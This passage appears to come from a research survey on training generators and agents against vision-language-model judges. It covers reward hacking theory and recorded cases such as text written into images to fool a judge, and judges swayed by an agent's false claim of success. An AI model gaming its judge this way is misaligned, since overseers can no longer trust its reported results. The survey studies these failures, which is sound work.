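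Judges given only the code misjudged pages because the same page structure can look quite different under different styling. They might even give a high score to code that produced a blank page. With only video, judges could see such failures, but they didn't perceive fine detail well enough to tell good recreations apart.

Video was more useful than code here, whereas Li and colleagues found code more useful than screenshots. The tasks explain at least part of this difference, since WebVR's experts judged resemblance to a recording, while WebDevJudge's annotators gave priority to working features. Kimi-K2.5's 96% (48 correct answers out of 50) is therefore evidence about appearance and motion. A recording of scrolling and hovering would not reveal whether an order form sends the order.

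### When the verdict is about an action

A policy rewarded by a judge can learn to produce attempts that only look successful. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, observed this with a simulated robot arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The reward came entirely from a VLM that watched the attempt and judged whether it had succeeded. Over five training runs, the policy earned more and more reward but never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

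False acceptances are especially harmful early in training, when real successes are rare. In a related can-placing task, the judge recognised every completed attempt but also accepted 26.1% of unfinished ones. If those rates held for a policy that succeeds once in 100 attempts, the judge would reward the one success and about 26 failures. Roughly 96% of the rewards would reinforce failed attempts.

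The team's remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instructions before training. It cuts a few human or scripted demonstrations into clips that stop at different moments, most of them before the task is complete. A second VLM proposes new instructions, and the method keeps those that score best on

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The small weight makes avoiding false acceptances the priority. For the can, the new instructions cut false acceptances from 26.1% to zero, but the judge recognised only 68.8% of completed attempts, down from 100%. These rates come from the clips used to choose the instructions, so they are probably too favourable. The clips also show only the early stages of successful attempts, not the failures that a policy might produce when trained to maximise reward.

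Even so, policies trained with the new instructions completed more tasks, both in simulation and on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot. On one simulated task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true outcome. Some of the instructions worked because they matched the judge's perceptual errors. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the judge identified it as red next to the gripper.

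Agents that operate computers pose the same problem on a larger scale. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers, 57% of which failed. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The team tested 27 VLM judges, giving each the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions. A hard set of 284 attempts, 70% of them failures, came mostly from cases on which the annotators had disagreed.

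| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 95.7% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1% | 54.9% | 97.7% | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was the most accurate judge, at 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard one. A judge that rejected everything would do equally well on the hard set but would be useless as a reward. Most of the judges were lenient. Accepting an incomplete task made up two thirds of the errors across all 27 judges and was the most common error for each.

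The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point and reversed 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness did. An agent could therefore mislead the judges by announcing success after a failed attempt. A page-writing policy might mislead its judge in a similar way if the judge reads the code, since comments can describe features that don't work.

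Extra reasoning barely helped the strongest judges, and a majority vote among the top three gained only about a point because those judges tended to fail on the same attempts. Cost is also an obstacle, as Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run of 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

They also trained a cheaper judge with 9 billion parameters, OS-Shepherd, on about 97,000 examples on which several strong judges had agreed. It would cost about $68 to produce the same number of verdicts. On the hard set, training raised the share of failures it caught from 14.1% to 57.6%, but the share of real successes it accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%.

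## The argument that optimising an imperfect judge yields unwanted outputs

The accuracy tests described so far have a judge score a fixed set of outputs. Training differs because the policy changes in response to the scores. A general argument predicts that this will eventually produce outputs that users don't want. It has four premises:

1. The judge's scores differ somewhere from what users want.
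2. Training searches for outputs with high scores.
3. The search reaches outputs on which the scores and the users' wishes differ.
4. Nothing else in the reward pulls the policy back from those outputs.

If all four hold, training will at some point favour pages that score well but serve users badly. The argument doesn't establish how soon that happens or how bad the pages are.

### Differences between the judge and the users

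Existing image rewards sometimes differ from people's judgements. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of generated images in which one image contained malformed or distorted objects and the other did not. Eight existing rewards scored the image without these defects higher in only 39% to 68% of pairs, counting ties as half right, where guessing would give 50%.

A more serious objection is that such differences need not matter, because a judge could ignore some details and still never score a worse page above a better one. Skalse and colleagues show that this is possible with the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. But if the reward counts only the attic, it is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic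 alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

In this example, leaving things out of the reward is harmless as long as they matter no more in total than the least important thing the reward counts. A judge given only a screenshot leaves out whether the buttons work, how fast the page loads and how it looks on a phone. Together these matter more to a shopper than colour harmony, which the judge does count, so the judge fails this condition.

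The formal definition compares policies instead of single outputs. Let J(π) be the average reward of the outputs of policy π. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_judge(π) < J_judge(π′) and J_users(π) > J_users(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the judge's average score but makes users worse off. The main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every other policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from its own. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies that give every token a nonzero probability meets this condition.

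A judge can fail this test even if it puts single pages in the right order. Suppose users value three versions of a page at 10, 4 and 0, and the judge scores them 10, 6 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle version averages 6 from the judge and 4 from users. A policy that writes the best version half the time and the worst version the other half averages 5 from both. The first policy therefore gets the higher average score from the judge, even though users value the second more.

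This failure is mild, since a policy that kept raising its score would eventually write the version users like best. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They prove that any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour has unhackable rewards that are neither constant nor identical to the true one. A neural network falls between the two cases. It can vary its probabilities continuously, but it has far fewer parameters than there are possible pages, so it can't make every slight change the theorem assumes.

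*Correlated Proxies* sets a threshold closer to what a developer would worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy is hackable if

J_users(π*) < J_users(π_start)

where π* is the policy that maximises the proxy. The judge of the three page versions passes this test. Whether a real judge passes depends on which outputs get its very highest scores, so an error there matters far more than one among mediocre pages.

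### How training finds high scores

Real training runs are short and stop far below the highest score the judge could give. ReLook, for instance, trained for at most 40 steps. The search may therefore be too weak to find the judge's errors.

But unwanted outputs can become common before the search reaches the maximum. Each update makes outputs that score above their group's average more likely, and the effect compounds. Suppose 1% of a policy's pages display an invented design award, and the award raises the judge's score enough for each update to multiply the odds of such a page by 1.1. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after 40 updates 31% of pages display the award, and after 100 updates 99% do. If each update multiplied the odds by only 1.02, the share after 40 updates would be about 2%.

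Short training therefore protects against habits that the judge rewards only slightly. It also limits the benefit of training, because genuine improvements compound in the same way. The outcome depends on which habits raise the score most and how common they are when training starts.

### Why accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak assurance

A judge's errors can matter even if it is right about nearly everything the policy writes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, explains that typical outputs fall outside the region where a measure fails, but hard optimisation leads away from typical outputs.

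Selection can cause trouble even among outputs that the policy already produces. Suppose 1% of its pages fool the judge, meaning that they are bad but score higher than all the others. A test that draws pairs of pages at random will contain no such page in 0.99², or about 98%, of pairs. A judge that is right about all other pages would therefore reach roughly 98% accuracy. But the best-scoring of 64 pages is one of the bad ones with probability

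1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of pages and for a rarer fault.

| | 1% of pages fool the judge | 0.1% of pages fool the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair contains no such page | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Best of 16 is such a page | 14.9% | 1.6% |
| Best of 64 is such a page | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Best of 1,000 is such a page | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

In GRPO with groups of 16, about 15% of groups would contain at least one output from the 1%, and that output would receive the largest advantage in its group. Rodriguez and colleagues produced 2,048 drawings per step, and at that scale even a fault in 0.1% of outputs would appear about twice per step.

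A human check of 100 random pairs would probably not reveal the fault. If 1% of pages have it, the check would include two bad pages on average, and two disagreements in 100 look like ordinary differences of opinion. There is also a 13% chance that the check would include no bad pages.

The choice of test outputs can also hide larger errors. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five text reward models that differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy itself. A separate, high-quality reward model served as the true reward. The reward model trained only on an existing dataset ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's outputs ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. The first would look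 much better on a standard benchmark, but reward models with this pattern trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

The relevant quantity is reward fidelity, or how closely a proxy reward's ranking of outputs matches the true objective's, including outputs that the policy will produce later in training. A judge's accuracy on the starting policy's outputs is a better measure of this than its accuracy on a public dataset, but it is still weak evidence of how accurate the judge will be on the policy's outputs 500 updates later.

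### Four ways a score comes apart from its goal

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

**Regressional.** A score that contains random error selects for the error as well as for quality. If a policy writes 16 equally good bakery pages, the one with the highest score is merely the luckiest. For normally distributed quality and independent, normally distributed error, Gao and colleagues give the share of a high score that reflects real quality:

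Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, a page that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average in quality. Every inexact measure has this effect. It wastes effort but does not by itself make outputs worse, because under these assumptions a higher score still means higher expected quality.

An extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds among ordinary outputs breaks down at extreme values. Extra white space improves most crowded pages, so a judge might learn to associate it with good design. Optimising for that judge's score could then produce a nearly empty page. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness in generated images to detect this kind of drift.

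The causal form of the argument applies when two things go together without one producing the other. On existing websites, a polished order button usually works because the developer took care over both its looks and its code. A policy can draw the polished button without writing the code. This raises the judge's score without making the button work, so the button's looks no longer indicate whether it works.

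In the **adversarial** case, someone who knows the measure can act to exploit it. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In training, the reward takes the place of the bounty. A page might carry a line of small print declaring the design flawless, which a VLM can read and a visitor would ignore. The policy needn't understand the judge to produce such a line, since it can appear by chance and training can reinforce it. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-family models were too weak for deliberate manipulation and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

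These mechanisms need different remedies. Scoring each page several times and averaging the results reduces random error, and with it the regressional effect, but does not correct a judge that consistently overrates white space, polished buttons or self-praise.

### The over-optimisation curve

The rise and fall of the true score that Gao and colleagues observed follows a regular curve. Their true score came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, and then optimised language models against these proxies. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted the true score was

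R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and R is the gain in true reward. The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit erodes. The logarithm is natural.

The peak is where the slope, α − β − β log d, equals zero:

d_peak = e^(α/β − 1)

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward peaks at d = 2.72, with a gain of 1.36. The peak is fairly flat, with gains of 1.31 at d = 2 and 1.23 at d = 4, so stopping somewhat early or late loses little reward. True reward returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β) = 7.39 and then falls below that level, leaving the policy worse than before training. At d = 10, it is 1.51 below the starting level.

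Estimating these constants requires measuring the true objective at several distances. A developer can't infer them from the proxy reward, which keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

They link the curve to two of the four mechanisms. They attribute the initial gap between proxy and true gains mainly to regressional error, and the later fall in true reward to extremal error, as the policy's outputs move away from those on which the reward model was trained. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

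All these fits come from text models, with a reward model used in place of people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but it too covered only text, and it used GPT-4's choices to measure quality.

The evidence from images is less complete. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator on CLIP's score alone and tracked three other scores. ICT mainly measures how well an image fits its prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preference. The table shows how each score changed from the original model.

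| Scorer | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the reward) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The reward rose while both preference scores fell, much as happens past the peak of the curve. But the preference scores never rose before falling, and ICT improved throughout. The simplest reading is that the images followed their prompts better but looked worse. The table again uses other scorers in place of people, and training steps in place of KL divergence, so it can't confirm the formula.

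Other work on images describes a similar pattern. According to *GRPO-Guard* (2025), gains in the proxy typically match perceived quality "only for a short period". When Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on HPS alone, its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000 planned steps.

The shape of a visual curve would probably depend on the training method as well as the judge. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) compared its own method for training image generators with several others at equal levels of reward, and found that its method kept images more varied and closer to their prompts. A peak measured with one method may therefore not apply to another.

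### Whether a better judge is enough

Better judges help. Gao and colleagues found that β fell steadily as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above, the peak moves from d = 2.72 to 4.48 and the gain there rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Ba and colleagues likewise found weak scorers more prone to reward hacking. CLIP, the reward in their table, matched human choices only 60.3% of the time, against 88.5% for HP.

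But under this formula, any positive β still produces a peak followed by a fall. A better judge allows more optimisation before the fall but doesn't prevent it.

Improving a judge by collecting more votes also has diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives an upper limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

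Here σ is the spread of true quality among outputs, and p is the share of all outputs that are possible answers to a given request. The derivation assumes that true quality is normally distributed. The limit holds however the developer uses the comparisons. In the most favourable case, p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousand times as many comparisons raise the limit by less than 40%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy can't raise the limit.

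An experiment supported the predicted dependence on data. Smaller models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a text reward model with 70 billion parameters. The best true gain closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted far worse (0.571). The experiment selected or reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy. The limit also applies more directly to preference scorers than to VLM judges, which may not have learned from votes on the task.

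Razin and colleagues prove that even a reward that ranks outputs with perfect accuracy can train a policy slowly if it gives the policy's likely outputs nearly equal scores. The minimum time to achieve a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes this minimum ten times longer.

They tested this by compressing the differences in the true reward while keeping its order. The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the five learned reward models. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned model raised the true reward more than training on the uncompressed true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, learned rewards made the true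 reward plateau sooner and could make it fall.

This result doesn't directly support the main argument, because slow training does not produce unwanted outputs. But it shows that the best judge for a short run may not be the most accurate one, which makes it tempting to accept errors in return for speed. In another of the paper's experiments, a public reward model with low accuracy had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training on it produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the largest increase in the true reward.

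GRPO partly avoids the problem, since dividing by the standard deviation restores small but reliable differences. It can't restore differences that are missing from the judge's scores. In AUV-Bench, for example, the original and damaged pages mostly received equal scores.

### Whether a KL penalty is enough

The last premise, that nothing else in the reward counteracts the judge's errors, is false of many systems as stated. Gates reject broken pages, geometric rules penalise overlapping furniture, and some rewards combine several scorers. But each of these affects only what it measures. A page with an invented award still renders correctly, so it passes the gate. Hong and colleagues combined a preference scorer with an object detector and got more balanced results, but the images still contained malformed objects because neither reward penalised them.

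A KL penalty has a wider reach, since it applies to every change in the policy, good or bad. Suppose ordinary pages score 6 and the 1% of pages with an invented award score 9. Under a penalty of λ points per unit of KL divergence, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the starting probability of each page by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The odds of an invented award become

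(1/99) · e^(3/λ)

The share of pages that display one is 4% with λ = 2, 17% with λ = 1 and 80% with λ = 0.5. A genuinely better layout that started at 1% and scored 9 would become just as common.

The policy also does not have to change much to use a trick of this kind. If it already produces the trick 1% of the time, producing it every time requires a KL divergence of only log 100, or 4.6. In the example curve above, true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4, so a limit set there would still allow the trick.

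Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome of optimising a judge depends on how often it makes extreme errors. They model the proxy reward as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy but are no more useful than it.

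Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 outputs raises its average score by at least one point, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. If it instead produces scores above a million once in a million outputs, the average still rises by at least one point, and the divergence falls to about 0.00003. Almost all its outputs are unchanged, so users see no improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless for the true goal or harmful to it.

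A judge that scores from 0 to 10 can't produce such extremes, and Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. They also looked for heavy tails in two open text reward models and found mostly light ones. When they searched for token sequences with extreme scores, they found that a policy using the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35. The catastrophic case is therefore unlikely to apply to a VLM judge with a fixed scale, though it could apply to a scorer with unbounded output.

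Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty can raise true value without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound. Independence is the doubtful assumption. In one of their counterexamples, the judge errs only on outputs of middling quality, and its errors there average zero but vary more than quality does. The highest scores then go to overrated middling outputs, and selecting for still higher scores never leads to an excellent one. A VLM judge could behave like this if it scored outstanding and terrible pages reliably but sometimes gave a slick, ordinary page an extremely high score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

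The penalty was more useful in experiments with image generators. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained a model to put the right objects in the right arrangement, with and without a KL penalty. Both versions reached 0.95 on the task. On separate prompts, the version without the penalty scored lower on two measures of image quality (4.93 against 5.25, and 2.77 against 4.01) and on three preference scores. When the reward was PickScore, removing the penalty did not reduce image quality but made the images much less varied.

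This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping, because *Flow-GRPO* compared finished models instead of policies at equal KL divergence. But *GRPO-Guard* warns that a heavy penalty can slow gains in true quality as well as in the proxy.

KL divergence is also a doubtful measure of the amount of reward hacking. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) treats its lower divergence from the original image model as a sign of less hacking. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare training methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than picking the best of n outputs did for a similar gain. A small, targeted change to the policy can alter behaviour greatly, and a large one may affect neither the proxy nor the true reward.

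The results in *Flow-GRPO* also depended on a good starting model. That model already made attractive images, so staying close to it preserved a quality that the task reward ignored. More than half of the web pages that ReLook's policy produced at the start of training failed to render, so staying close to that policy would preserve much less of what users want.

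## What training against visual judges has produced

The argument above predicts that optimising an imperfect judge will eventually produce unwanted outputs, but not what they will look like. The recorded failures are of four main kinds: outputs that mislead the judge about what they show, outputs with defects that the judge misses, outputs that take a common preference too far, and outputs that differ too little from one another.

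Most of these failures come from image generators optimised with preference scorers, so they are only indirect evidence about VLM judges, which follow written instructions and can read text in a picture. Two of the studies used search instead of training. A search adjusts one image until it scores well and leaves the generator unchanged. It can show that a reward gives high scores to bad images, but not how soon training would produce them.

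### Fooling the judge

In DDPO, the 2023 method for training image generators, a VLM described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add writing that resembled the number instead of drawing that many animals, and the writing fooled the VLM. Kevin Black and colleagues found this by looking at the images, which is enough to confirm the harm because anyone can count the animals.

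In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) found the same trick in a search. Their generator turns random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, the program predicts the finished picture, asks a VLM a yes/no question about it, and changes the unfinished picture to make "yes" more likely. The reward is the finer yes/no scale described earlier, which compares the probabilities of the two answers.

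One prompt asked for an analogue clock showing exactly 4:45, and the VLM was asked whether the clock showed 4:45. The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face, which earned a high reward even though the hands were not set to that time. The VLM's answer was not entirely wrong, because the question did not mention the hands, and a clock with 4:45 written on it does show 4:45 in a sense.

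Longer instructions could rule out such tricks, but with four or more conditions the search tended to get stuck on mediocre images. Splitting the instructions into separate questions worked better. The VLM answered whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was at 9 and whether the second hand was at 12, and the reward was the sum of the three answers. This produced clocks with the right time, though the first question is still a little loose. It accepts an hour hand that has barely passed 4, but at 4:45 the hand should be three quarters of the way to 5.

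Sabour and colleagues illustrate the failure with this one clock and don't report how often such tricks occurred. Optimising a VLM's answers usually seems to have helped. On a benchmark of 600 prompts, the search raised the average share of images that met each criterion from 58.2% to 75.6%. A different VLM graded the images, so the gain is unlikely to come only from quirks of the VLM in the reward, though errors the two VLMs share would still count as gains. The share of images with correct lettering rose from 3.7% to 47.7%. So a generator that rarely writes legibly can still learn, or be steered, to put the answer in writing.

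A policy that writes web pages can use this trick more easily, because it normally produces text. The judges of computer-using agents in OSReward already relied more on the agents' written accounts than on the screenshots. A policy can also fool a judge without text. In the robot experiments behind Demo2Reward, a policy earned reward for picking up a nut but never fitted it onto the peg, as the simulator's record confirmed.

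### Defects the judge misses

Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an image generator. They compared three rewards: the preference scorer HPS; Grounding DINO, a detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture; and ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A further run combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

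Each reward mainly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but lowered measures of whether the picture contained the right objects in the right arrangement. Training on the detector or ORM did the opposite. The HPS images had vivid, oversaturated colours, while the other two rewards produced plain scenes built around the requested object. Distorted objects appeared under every reward, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

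To find out why, Hong and colleagues used the 202 human-labelled pairs of clean and distorted images mentioned earlier. The table shows the results for six of the eight rewards.

| Reward | Type | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Distorted image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | Scorer built on CLIP | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | Preference scorer | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | Preference scorer | 133 | 7 | 62 |
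| UnifiedReward | Fine-tuned VLM | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ORM | Fine-tuned VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |

With ties counted as half right, Aesthetic Score was correct 42% of the time, HPS 53% and UnifiedReward 65%. UnifiedReward, a VLM, gave both images the same score in almost half of all pairs, but it chose correctly in 86 of the other 110 (78%). In GRPO, a tie neither rewards nor penalises the distortion. HPS, a scorer, never tied, and its 108 correct choices are consistent with guessing. Aesthetic Score chose the distorted image more often than guessing usually would, so training on it could spread distortions.

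The labels on these pairs show that the rewards miss defects that people notice, but not that training made those defects more common. Hong and colleagues used other models to assess that. None of the rewards meaningfully reduced distortions as measured by ArtifactReward, their own VLM-based detector. GPT-4o also graded the trained generators from 0 to 1 on a separate benchmark.

| Reward in training | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
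|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

For the smaller model, every reward raised the realism grade, including those that couldn't detect distortions. The generator improved overall, but the distortions remained. For the larger model, HPS and the detector each lowered realism, perhaps because a reward that ignores part of quality can do more harm to a model that starts out better. ORM, the only VLM among the rewards, improved both grades at both sizes. GPT-4o could also miss some distortions, and no human raters compared the generators before and after training.

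The clearest case of a VLM judge used in training failing to detect worse output is still the one from browser games, where the policy simplified the visuals and dropped features.

### Missed errors in charts and tables

Reproducing a given chart or table is a firmer test because there is a correct result to compare with. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write code that redraws a chart or table from an image. They compared three rewards, only one of which was a VLM judge.

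The first reward, used for tables, was TEDS, which compares the text and structure of the written table with the correct one without looking at the rendering. Another used DINO, a vision model that turns pictures into vectors, to measure how similar the rendering was to the original. (It is a different model from the Grounding DINO detector.) For the third, the team fine-tuned a VLM, also called Visual-ERM, to list the differences between the two pictures and grade the severity of each. For code that renders, the reward is

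r = 1 + (1 − S / S_max)

where S is the total severity of the differences and S_max is the highest total in the batch for that type of task. A perfect copy earns 2, and the worst copy in the batch earns about 1.

The first two rewards could miss serious errors. DINO gave a similarity above 0.99 to a chart with errors in its colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis. DINO's makers trained it to recognise content despite small shifts, which is useful for identifying a cat but not for checking a data point. TEDS gave a score of 0.92 to a table with errors in its headers and numbers.

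During training on charts, the text-based and DINO rewards rose quickly and then levelled off, while Visual-ERM's reward kept rising. Liu and colleagues interpret the plateaus as reward hacking. The curves alone don't show this, because a similarity score also levels off when the copied charts are nearly perfect, and the three curves measure different things. The trained models' benchmark results are better evidence.

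| Reward in training | Charts | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| TEDS | – | 74.8 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 |

On charts, the DINO reward produced most of the improvement that Visual-ERM did, so its plateau can't have been reward hacking alone. On tables, it made the model much worse. A table with a wrong digit looks almost the same as the correct one, so a measure that is insensitive to small visual differences is a poor reward for tables.

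Training with TEDS as the reward had mixed results. The reward rose steadily during training, but on new tables the TEDS score improved by only 0.3 points and the output needed more character-level corrections. On a third test of table reading, the policy trained with TEDS scored 78.6, compared with 78.1 for the policy trained with Visual-ERM.

Visual-ERM misses many errors. In a test on 1,335 picture pairs, its strict F1 score was 42.1 out of 100. F1 combines the share of reported differences that are real with the share of real differences that the judge reports. GPT-5-mini labelled Visual-ERM's training data and also helped label this test, so the score may overstate Visual-ERM's accuracy. Training on Visual-ERM's judgements still improved results on both charts and tables. A judge can therefore miss many errors and still be a useful reward, at least over training of this length and where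 the correct picture is available for comparison.

The study's main comparisons don't use human ratings. This matters little for tables, because software can check the output against the correct text. The chart results are less certain, since half of each chart score comes from a GPT model's grade.

### A preference taken too far

A reward can also predict people's choices reasonably well and still lead to outputs that nobody asked for. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Visual-ERM's) introduces DiNa-LRM, a preference scorer built from an image generator instead of a VLM. It scores the generator's compressed internal representation of an image, which saves the computation needed to decode the image into pixels. Trained on about 800,000 comparisons, it predicted human choices correctly 71.5% of the time, averaged over four test sets.

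The team then used this scorer to train the same generator with a faster variant of *Flow-GRPO*'s method. Each step used 18 images for each of 32 prompts. The team also tracked PickScore, which was not part of the reward. Both scores rose at first. Later PickScore stalled or fell, while the reward fluctuated or levelled off.

By step 780, after about 450,000 images, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and it drifted towards an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt asked for realism. Liu and colleagues had also noticed that the scorer tended to give higher marks to images with people in them.

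The scorer may have learned this from voters who liked such images. A preference that holds on average can still be wrong for a particular request, such as one for an empty street at dawn. GRPO compares images made for the same prompt, so a general preference for people raises the relative score of images that contain them, whatever the prompt. Even a slight preference could have a large effect. If 10% of images contained an unrequested person at the start, and each update raised the odds of one appearing by 0.5%, the share would reach about 84% by step 780.

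It is also possible that voters did not prefer images with people. Such images in the scorer's training data may have won because they came from better generators or more careful prompts, and the scorer may have learned to reward the presence of people instead. Showing voters pairs of images that differ only in an unrequested person would help settle this. Liu and colleagues base their account on their own inspection of the images, so no one else has confirmed the preference or the harm.

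The HPS results for the larger Janus-Pro model show a similar trade-off more clearly. GPT-4o's aesthetics grade rose from 0.55 to 0.65 while its realism grade fell from 0.55 to 0.47, which is consistent with a scorer that rewards strong colours and a generator that overuses them. The closest case for a VLM-based reward is the darkening of images under UnifiedReward, described earlier. Finding the point at which more colour or shadow stopped improving the images would require a survey of human viewers.

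### Designs that look alike

Outputs can each satisfy the user and still be too similar as a group. Design Creativity Bench, published in October 2026, tested 15 leading models on 160 briefs for user interfaces. Pipeline Mag's *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026), an AI-written article about the benchmark, reports that every model met more than 90% of the briefs' requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2% and GPT-6 Astra 99.1%, while the comparison human designs met 98.0%.

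The benchmark also measured how much the designs differed from one another, with higher scores meaning greater difference. The average score was 0.592 between designs by two different models and 0.764 between a human design and a model's design. Across different briefs, designs by a single model scored 0.581 and human designs scored 0.902.

The second comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The human designs were adapted from work in two online galleries, Behance and one run by Kombai, the company behind the benchmark. If many designers made them, the benchmark compared the variety among many people's work with the variety in one model's. Kombai also has an interest in the result, because it sells a design tool meant to give AI-made interfaces more taste. The finding that models resemble one another more than they resemble human work is less affected by the mismatch between many designers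 and one model, but Kombai's interest applies to it too.

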